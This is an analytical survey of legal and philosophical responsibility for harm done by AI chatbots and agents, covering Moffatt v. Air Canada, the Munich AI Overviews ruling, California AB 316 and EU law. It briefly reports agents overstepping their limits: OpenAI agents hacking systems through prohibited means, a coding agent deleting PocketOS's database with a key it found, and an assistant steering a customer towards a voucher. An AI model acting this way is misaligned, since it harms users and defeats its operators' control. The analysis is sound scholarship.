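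Kiener is right to separate answering for a harm from being punished for it. An officer can't make herself guilty by saying that she is. But when answering is voluntary, the people with the most to explain may be the least willing to do it, and an organisation can press a junior employee into the role. Requiring a company to pay for harm without proof of fault avoids both problems, but it doesn't necessarily produce an explanation.

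### Whom do people blame?

The public may assign blame differently from philosophers. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a backup driver shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When a human and a machine both erred, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

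Awad and colleagues worry that juries might therefore pay too little attention to defects in automated cars. The same could happen with agents if people blame whoever clicked "approve" for a faulty product. But people may react differently to software that talks than to a car. A 2025 study by Noh found that ordinary people often treat AI systems as moral agents while denying that the systems are conscious.

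John Danaher's *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) suggests that this matters because people want to punish someone for serious harm and may look for a scapegoat if no one deserves punishment. The officer Sparrow worries about is an obvious target.

### Might some gaps be welcome?

Königs doubts that it would be so bad even if nobody were responsible for some deaths. A weapon can spare civilians and avoid excessive harm whether or not anyone is responsible for its actions. Sparrow says that killing people without anyone being responsible treats them "like vermin". Königs replies that there are other ways to show respect, such as building a monument or observing a minute's silence. He argues that the best way is to avoid killing civilians, which might even require autonomous weapons.

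Sparrow thinks a soldier's family is entitled to know who decided to kill him and why, and they can't learn that from a monument. But if the weapons saved many lives, it would be hard to reject them for this reason alone.

Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that Königs's position makes no sense, because calling something a gap already implies that it should not be there. This looks like a dispute about words, since Königs had already noted that if responsibility gaps are problematic by definition, he would say they don't exist.

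In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher gives a more interesting defence of responsibility gaps. Some decisions are wrong in some way whatever we choose. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may follow every rule and still feel guilty for years. People often pass such decisions to somebody else, who then carries the burden. Danaher argues that delegating them to a machine could spare everyone that burden, but only if we accept that no one is responsible for the choice.

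People may use the same relief to avoid decisions they should make themselves. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), Filler considers the main ethical risk of military AI to be that commanders may use it as a pretext for giving up their own judgement. The die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that this worry is realistic, since people cheated far more when they could give a machine a vague goal. Danaher's case is strongest where both options are equally bad. Even then, a hospital that lets a machine choose which of two patients gets a ventilator is still accountable for having only one.

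### A theorem about shared responsibility

In April 2026, a paper presented a mathematical version of the responsibility gap for groups of people and AI agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, divide responsibility for an outcome into shares and propose four axioms for doing so fairly:

- Attributability: someone can have a share only if their action affected the probability of the outcome.
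- Foreseeability: nobody's share can be larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome when they acted.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member of the group has a share above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and agents influence each other. For example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose notes go back to the diagnostic model. Each agent has an autonomy score from 0 to 1, calculated by multiplying how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

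Let Λ be the lowest score among the agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that, for certain outcomes of the loop as a whole, no member's foresight can exceed 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability axiom, no member's share can exceed it either. In a loop of n members, the shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so the axioms contradict each other when

n(1 − Λ) < 1, which is the same as Λ > 1 − 1/n.

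With three members, the threshold is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so at least a tenth belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight boards can't solve this unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

The foreseeability axiom is hard to accept. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins it, fires at a stranger and kills her. He could foresee her death with a probability of only one in six, so the axiom gives him at most a sixth of the responsibility, though most of us would say he is fully responsible. Nobody else can take the rest, so the axioms conflict even in a case with one person and no AI. The foreseeability axiom also rewards ignorance, because an operator who stops reading an agent's reports can foresee less and so has a smaller maximum share of responsibility.

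The limit on foresight is doubtful too. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from how little people know about an agent's choices, but an outcome can be easy to foresee even when the choices are not. If twelve patients need ventilators and the hospital has ten, everyone knows that two will go without, although nobody can predict which two the agent will leave out. Himmelreich draws the same distinction between a particular bombing and the risk of one.

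Tibebu and Shemtaga also state that a fair division always exists below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which low autonomy doesn't guarantee.

The paper offers little evidence about real deployments. Its hospital example has a Λ of 0.175 and its financial trading example has a Λ of 0.621. Both are below the threshold, and the trading system crosses it only when the agents become more autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga chose these values themselves. They also ran 3,000 simulated groups, but acknowledge that these test only whether the model is internally consistent.

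Even below the threshold, the result may not be reassuring, because agents as well as people can receive shares of responsibility. If a loop in the trading example contains one trader and two agents, the trader's share is at most 37.9 per cent. The agents would have to bear at least 62 per cent, although Sparrow and many others deny that machines can be responsible. A group without any loop between people and agents counts as governable however autonomous its agents are. That would seem to include OpenAI's agents while they coordinated on a message board that no person was answering.

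Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the contradiction disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. The theorem is therefore best read as showing that one strict way of dividing responsibility among individuals can fail, not that nobody can answer for what groups of people and agents do.

### Making the agent a legal person

If no human can answer for an agent's actions, the law could hold the agent itself responsible by making it a legal person. A legal person is anything that can have legal rights and duties, such as a company. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year.

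To avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or rational, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. An AI agent could make contracts and face penalties, for instance, without having the right to vote. In the paper's main example, an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, so there is no owner to sue when it eventually harms someone.

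Leibo and colleagues compare this agent to a ship. Shipowners may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

The comparison has an important weakness. A ship is valuable and can't be in two places at once, but someone may be able to copy an agent's software before a court seizes it, and the seized copy may be worth very little. An agent with money of its own could pay compensation, but only until the money ran out.

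Personhood could also protect the companies behind agents. Suppose the phone company registers its customer service agent as a separate legal person and gives it 10,000 dollars. The agent then causes losses of 2 million dollars. If customers can sue only the agent, they recover half a per cent of their losses, and the phone company keeps the profits from earlier years. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned of this kind of abuse in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). Maritime law also offers a precedent for their worry. An American statute of 1851 lets shipowners who were not personally at fault limit their liability for many accidents to the ship's value afterwards.

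Lawmakers could prevent much of this by keeping the company liable alongside its agent, or by requiring enough insurance to cover likely claims. But if the company remains fully liable, making its agent a legal person adds little for the victim. The proposal is more useful for the ownerless agents that Leibo and colleagues describe, or for agents whose owners nobody can find, and only if the agent has assets to seize. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that lawyers who propose such changes may overlook the importance of keeping people morally responsible. A payment from the agent's account would compensate a victim without giving anyone at the company a reason to explain what went wrong.

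## Air Canada's chatbot and the defence that the AI did it

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot was simpler than an agent because it only gave information, and the dispute was over a few hundred dollars. But a company could try the same argument after its agent cancelled the wrong contract or emptied the wrong account. A German court, the California legislature and the head of an American regulator have since rejected similar arguments.

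### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that people who had "already travelled" could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid the full fare both ways and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded applications after the trip. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

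Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the answer. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt brought a claim without a lawyer.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect describing the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The now famous phrase about a separate entity is Rivers's paraphrase, though Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, attributes it to the airline. Air Canada's actual argument was still odd, because companies are normally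 liable for what their human representatives tell customers.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site less than another, or check one against the other.

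He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been $670.88 by the decision's own figures, because two of the sums are each wrong by ten dollars in the airline's favour.

### An error that nobody had to explain

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older kind that repeated sentences an employee had written. The answer might also have been correct under an earlier policy. Rivers did not need to know why the chatbot gave that answer, because he could compare it with the airline's policy and see that the two disagreed.

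Moffatt only had to show that the airline had carelessly made a false statement and that it was reasonable to believe it. In the hiring cases, by contrast, an applicant who alleges discrimination has to show something about why the model rejected her, because the reason is what makes the rejection wrongful.

The decision leaves some doubt about how careful a company has to be. Rivers wrote that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, which sounds like liability for every error. But he also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. If an airline tested its chatbot on 10,000 refund questions and corrected every mistake it found, it might have a good defence to a negligence claim when the chatbot made a new one. Air Canada offered no evidence of this kind, so Rivers did not have to decide the point.

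Air Canada disputed the claim but never said what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that its evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure. A court could draw the same inference if an operator refused to produce its agent's instructions or logs. The inference would be less fair if the operator said nothing about the inner workings of a network that nobody can explain.

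Moffatt got a refund, but because the chatbot's answer was not explained, the case did not show how many other grieving passengers had received the same one. Few people would pursue a claim this small for over a year, and some would have had no screenshot.

### Google's summaries in Munich

Moffatt was a customer who had believed the chatbot, but the victims in a German case two years later had not asked the AI anything. Google displays AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, one of them wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the false claims concerned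 two publishers and that Google had not corrected them after a cease-and-desist letter.

Google argued that users could check the summaries themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. Air Canada had made a similar argument when it pointed to the correct page on its website. The argument is even weaker in Google's case, because a warning to users does little for whoever the summary is about. A publisher loses business when readers believe it runs scams, even if those readers were careless.

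Google has also said that it designs the overviews to "reflect" what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court instead treated the summaries as Google's own content because they contained claims of their own, whereas an ordinary search result points to somebody else's page. Bastian (2026) reports in The Decoder that the court therefore did not apply the liability rules for search engines, and that it gave AI-generated opinions less free-speech protection. The court's reasoning does not depend on how the model came to associate the publishers with scams.

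Google had to pay 80 per cent of the legal costs, which suggests that it lost on most points but not all. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reports that the company said on 12 June that it would appeal, and that it described the errors as "specific and narrow". The ruling may therefore be overturned.

Schneier estimates that an error rate of 10 per cent would mean 16,000 false summaries a second, although this assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors would harm nobody, but a company that publishes on this scale can predict that some will be defamatory, even if it can't predict which. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

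American courts might be more lenient, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Schneier argues in response that an AI summary rewrites other people's words and exercises editorial discretion, much as a newspaper does. That is convincing when the accusation appears in none of the source pages, but less clearly so when the summary accurately repeats somebody else's lie.

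### California bars the defence

California has ruled out this defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

The legislature acted as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and cited Air Canada as one who had tried. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would read the bill as excluding all evidence about the AI. The California Legislature's *AB 316* records that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained. Defendants can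 still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

Suppose the phone company's agent disconnects a dentist's line by mistake, and she loses a day's appointments. The company can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. But it can argue that the mistake didn't cause the loss, because a power cut had closed her surgery that day anyway. It can also argue that nobody could have expected the agent to disconnect a line in response to a question about a bill. Or it can blame the developer for a faulty update.

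The argument that the harm was unforeseeable can come close to the one California has barred, since "nobody could have known it would do that" sounds much like "it did that by itself". But a company that argues this has to discuss what it knew or should have known, including test results, earlier complaints and the developer's warnings. Whether the argument succeeds may depend largely on how broadly the court describes the harm. A company may not foresee that its agent will disconnect a dentist after a billing question, but it can easily foresee that the agent will sometimes make the wrong change to an account. Himmelreich's distinction between a particular bombing and the risk of one applies here too.

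The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It creates no new liability, and the dentist still has to prove every part of her claim.

### A regulator rejects the vocabulary

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. He objects to the idea of an agent that acts independently. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, someone asked him about OpenAI's report to Australia that one of its agents had hacked a government health portal. Ferguson said he would continue to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and the idea that they have "wills and desires of their own", according to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot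 Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that his warning covers businesses that merely use agents.

Ferguson also said that when companies claim an agent broke loose, the audit trails often show that someone had instructed it to do what it did. This doesn't describe the intrusion into Hugging Face very well, because OpenAI told its agents to solve a test and they chose a means that their instructions prohibited. A hammer doesn't choose its target, so the comparison suits an agent that someone has ordered to hack a website much better than one that tries hacking because its task is too hard.

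The remarks are not law (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*), but they indicate how the agency may use its existing powers. Ferguson wants to try those powers before anyone writes new laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Within a week, an FTC spokesperson had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic (Associated Press, 2026, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*).

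The agency's written position on unintended errors has been more lenient. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort an AI's outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives". According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC attributes hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up, to technical limitations rather than design decisions, and does not consider them by themselves a concern under the main consumer protection provision.

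So a made-up answer about bereavement fares might not interest the FTC, even though the customer could sue over it. An airline that secretly ordered its assistant to promote vouchers would be closer to what the proposal condemns because its objective would be undisclosed, though commercial rather than ideological.

### Whose act it is, and whether it was wrong

These decisions and statements point towards a general rule that an operator is responsible for what its AI system says and does, as if the operator had said or done it. Schneier defends the rule by comparing AI systems with human staff. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors, and it is bound by the contracts its representatives sign. If software were an exception, companies could escape liability by replacing their employees with it.

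The rule also avoids much of the dispute about responsibility gaps, because a court can treat the chatbot's words as Air Canada's without deciding whether anyone at the airline deserves moral blame.

Once a court has decided whose act it was, it must still decide whether the act was wrongful. It can judge a false statement without examining how the system produced it. Computer-crime law is harder to apply because it generally requires intent, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may offer no clear answer for agents that hack.

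### An agent that breaks its instructions

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa describes how the agent, a Cursor product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its login details while working in a test environment. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the database. The deletion took about nine seconds, also erased the backups, and didn't require anyone's confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated.

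If one of the rental businesses had lost its bookings and sued, PocketOS could truthfully have said that the agent had broken its rules. That should not be enough, because an employer can be liable even for conduct it has forbidden, and because PocketOS controlled the agent's access as well as its instructions. As Brinsa points out, the agent never exceeded the access it had. A written rule against deleting data is a weak precaution if a working key to the database is in a file that the agent can read.

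The law has long dealt with harm from things that act by themselves but aren't persons. If a dog bites someone, its owner can't escape liability by saying the dog acted on its own. In many places the owner's liability depends partly on whether they knew the dog was dangerous, and operators have had plenty of warning about AI agents since summer 2026.

The rule needs limits, though, and one comes from Moffatt's case. Moffatt could recover only because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. If a customer tells the phone company's agent that she is the company's chief executive, and the agent gives her free calls for life, she can't reasonably believe the company agreed to this.

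That limit does not help when a stranger tricks an agent into harming somebody else, because the victim has not relied on anything. A researcher played such a trick when she impersonated Ash's owner and had Ash spread an accusation. Holding the operator liable seems fair if it left the agent open to an obvious trick, but much harder to justify if the attacker defeated good security.

### When developer and operator blame each other

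Air Canada was the only defendant in Moffatt's case, and the decision does not mention who supplied the chatbot. Google had built its own system. But often several companies contribute to what an agent does. Brinsa gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and email, and the maker of the application has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent discloses private information, the employee's request, the employer's connections and the application's setting have together caused the disclosure.

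California's new law stops both companies from blaming the AI, but they can still blame each other. This need not hurt the victim, because California generally makes each defendant at fault liable for the whole of a financial loss. If the dentist loses $10,000, and a jury finds the phone company 70 per cent at fault and the developer 30 per cent, she can collect the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the loss between them.

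Her case is harder to win if the phone company and the developer were both careful, or can make it look that way. The phone company says it tested the agent but could not inspect the model, and the developer says it tested the model but could not foresee how the phone company would use it. If the court believes both, her negligence claim fails, although she would probably have won if a careless clerk had cut off her line.

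One solution is to judge the agent's act as if an employee had done it. The court would then ask whether a careful clerk would have disconnected the line. If not, the phone company would pay, however carefully it had chosen and tested the agent, and could try to recover the money from the developer under their contract. Schneier's comparison with human staff suggests this approach, but neither Rivers's decision nor the California law adopts it. A claim against the developer could also rest on product liability, which concerns defects rather than careless conduct.

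### When nobody can find the operator

Moffatt knew whom to sue because Air Canada's name was on the website, but Scott Shambaugh did not know who was running the agent MJ Rathbun. A rule that holds operators responsible for their agents cannot be enforced against an operator nobody can identify.

A victim in Shambaugh's position could sue someone else, such as the makers of the agent software or the developer of the model. In California, those defendants could not argue in their defence that the agent had acted autonomously. They could still blame the missing operator, because the law expressly allows evidence of other people's fault. For losses that are not financial, such as damage to reputation, California generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. If a jury valued the damage at $50,000 and put 90 per cent of the fault on the unknown operator and 10 per cent on the software's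 maker, the victim might collect only $5,000.

The FTC has also retreated from blaming toolmakers for what their customers do. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce consumer reviews, and the agency alleged that this gave users the means to deceive people. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer a service for generating reviews (Holland & Knight, 2026). Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented. He argued, in Brinsa's summary, that the provider of a tool with lawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025.

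Ferguson's standard makes sense for free software. Few volunteers such as Shambaugh could afford to write any if they had to pay for whatever strangers did with it. The standard is less persuasive for a company that sells access to a model, because it has paying customers and could be required to know who they are.

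## European Union law on manipulation, explanation and proof

Jake Moffatt could win with one screenshot because the chatbot's statement was plainly false. People usually have less evidence when an AI system has steered them towards a bad choice, rejected them or injured them. The European Union (EU) has rules for all three situations. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of manipulation. The AI Act and data protection law entitle people to explanations of some decisions, and a revised directive on defective products makes it easier to prove that a product caused an injury.

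The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring models, but not the Act's existing ban on manipulation.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Right to information about automated decisions (data protection law) | 25 May 2018 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation and exploitation (AI Act, Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
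| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI (AI Act, Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation of high-risk decisions (AI Act, Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but perhaps of no use before 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems (AI Act) | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |

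### What the ban on manipulation covers

Article 5(1)(a) applies to companies that sell AI systems and to companies that use them. A system falls under the ban only if all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
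3. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a deceptive technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

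The original proposal covered only systems intended to change people's behaviour. Lawmakers later added wording to cover systems that have this effect, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts. But the rule also uses the word "purposefully", which suggests that intent is required. The European Commission resolves this conflict in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* by considering the technique rather than anyone's state of mind. A system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data can therefore break the rule even if nobody intended it to. On this point, the Commission cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues, whose definition of manipulation also depends on how a system behaves.

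The ban exempts incidental manipulation if the company that supplied the system took appropriate steps to prevent serious harm. Whether the ban applies may thus depend on how careful the company was, which is close to Michael Klenk's view of manipulation as a kind of negligence. The Commission also accepts that manipulation can be open, so the ban can cover a technique that people notice but cannot resist. A notice at the top of a chat window would therefore not automatically make the chat lawful.

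### A loss too small for the ban

Suppose a European airline used the assistant that recommended a $150 voucher over a $420 refund, and the customer took the advice. The assistant presented her lack of money as a reason to accept the smaller sum, so a regulator could reasonably call the technique manipulative or deceptive. The instruction to promote the voucher supplies the objective. Without that instruction, the assistant had always recommended the refund, so the customer would probably have chosen it.

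Article 5(1)(b) might also apply, but it is unclear how poor someone has to be. The AI Act's preamble gives the example of people in extreme poverty, and a customer who writes that money is tight may be much less poor than that.

Both rules also require significant harm. The customer lost $270. According to the European Commission, a regulator should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm lasts or can be undone. Most passengers would be annoyed to lose $270 but would soon make it up. If the loss left the customer unable to pay her rent and she lost her home, the harm would clearly be significant, but the regulator would also have to consider whether the airline could have foreseen this.

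If 100,000 passengers each lost $270, the airline would gain $27 million at their expense. The number of victims counts towards significance, but the Commission also writes that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case". On that reading, the airline could repeat a small harm any number of times without breaking the ban. The assistant that told a customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home would be much more likely to break it, because a single victim could die.

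The Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because breaking them interferes most with other people's freedoms and brings the highest fines. This is reasonable, since a fine of 7 per cent of turnover would be far too large for one pushy sales message. A narrow reading leaves most commercial manipulation to ordinary consumer law, which suits the airline case better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has no threshold of significant harm. A regulator only has to show that a misleading practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Even accurate information can be misleading if the company presents it in a way that distorts the choice.

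Consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people under that directive. Since 27 July 2026 they can also do so for breaches of the AI Act, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new power does not lower the Act's threshold of harm, so an organisation representing the airline's passengers would still do better to rely on consumer law.

A regulator may also need to see the assistant's instructions. National authorities gained their powers to enforce the AI Act on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) warned in July that most member states would not appoint their authorities in time. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office generally enforces the Act. The Omnibus lets the office order such a company to give it access to the system, explain the system and keep the relevant documents.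 Even with access, the regulator needs a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. The Commission concedes that a system's opacity "may affect the conclusion" about this link, but does not say whether doubt should count for or against the company.

### Refused a phone contract for ten euros a month

The rights to an explanation in the AI Act and data protection law cover only decisions that others make about a person. The airline's customer made the decision herself, so she has no such right.

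One of these rights comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

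An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to CK, however, indicated very good credit, and it explained only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain. The firm objected that the information was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce that decision, but the city found that the firm had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing more since losing. CK went to court again. A court-appointed expert concluded that she should receive the data about her, the formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within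 which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted her to see other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the firm had told her the truth.

The Viennese court then referred the legal questions to the CJEU, which held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a formula nor a description of every computational step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the assessment that had led to the refusal, including why that assessment differed from the score the company had shown her.

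The CJEU did not give CK an automatic right to other people's scores. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or data about third parties, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. This is a sensible answer to the secrecy that Cofone and Strandburg criticise, because the company no longer decides alone whether its secret outweighs the customer's interest.

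The ruling came more than five years after CK had won her case in Austria. The CJEU doesn't settle the dispute itself, so her case had to go back to the court in Vienna.

### Is an accurate description a reason?

A company can describe its procedure accurately without telling an applicant why it refused her. Suppose a lender scores people on age, time at their current address and payment history, with up to 30 points for each, and refuses anyone below 50. An applicant gets 20, 5 and 20 points, a total of 45. The lender writes that it gave three factors equal weight and that her total was too low. She can't tell from this that she lost the most points for time at her current address.

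It would be more useful to write that with three years at her address she would have received 15 points for that factor and passed with 55. The CJEU suggested that courts could accept this kind of explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result, but did not require it. The judgment states that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, while the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". Only the judgment is binding, but it also describes a right to an explanation of the result. That right exists to let people contest the decision. The lender's first letter would defeat that purpose, so it should not be enough.

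The word "actually" matters most for AI models that write their own explanations. If a hiring model favours women but its explanation cites problem-solving skills, the explanation does not describe the principles the model applied. If the model made the decision alone, an employer who forwards such an explanation without testing it risks breaking the law. Even if nobody can fully interpret the network, the employer can at least run a counterfactual test on the applicant's file and report the result.

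Even a faithful explanation doesn't show that the decision was justified. The applicant now knows that the lender refused her the loan because she recently moved house, but she may ask why this should count against someone who has always paid her bills. The right to information does not clearly require the lender to answer. If the lender made the automated decision with her consent or because a contract required it, the GDPR also gives her the right to have a human involved and to contest the decision. She would have to raise her question when contesting it, and the human reviewer could just repeat that her score was too low. A right to reasons therefore requires more than an accurate description.

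### Decisions that a person signs off

A company may escape the GDPR's rules on automated decisions if an employee makes the final choice. The CJEU limited this in an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that a credit score can itself count as the decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. But an employer whose recruiters weigh a model's ranking against their own impressions may still fall outside the rules.

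Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation when an operator makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output, in areas such as hiring and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right exists even when a human was involved in the decision.

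An employer might write that the model ranked an applicant 41st of 60, and that a recruiter interviewed the top ten. This describes the AI's role accurately but leaves out why she came 41st. It would be odd to call this a meaningful explanation of the decision, since her rank alone kept her from an interview, but the employer could argue from the law's wording that it is enough.

It is also uncertain when people can use Article 86. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these do not apply until 2 December 2027. An employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then.

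The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If this exemption extends to Article 86, an employer could keep using a screening model released in November 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under that article. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. The GDPR right has no such exemption, but a separate proposal to amend that regulation was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

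### Proving that a product was defective

Suppose a woman buys an AI agent to organise the files on her home computer, and her family photographs disappear. To get compensation from the maker for a defective product, she has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The maker knows much more about the product than she does. Chambers' *Defective by Design* notes that this imbalance has long blocked claims about sophisticated technology.

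With an opaque agent, even the maker's records may not be enough. They might show that the agent deleted the photographs, but not whether this was a flaw or a reasonable response to her request to clear out what she didn't need. If the court can't tell which it was and she bears the burden of proof, she will lose the case.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, and its maker can be liable even if it was not careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or first put into service on or after that date, while the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones.

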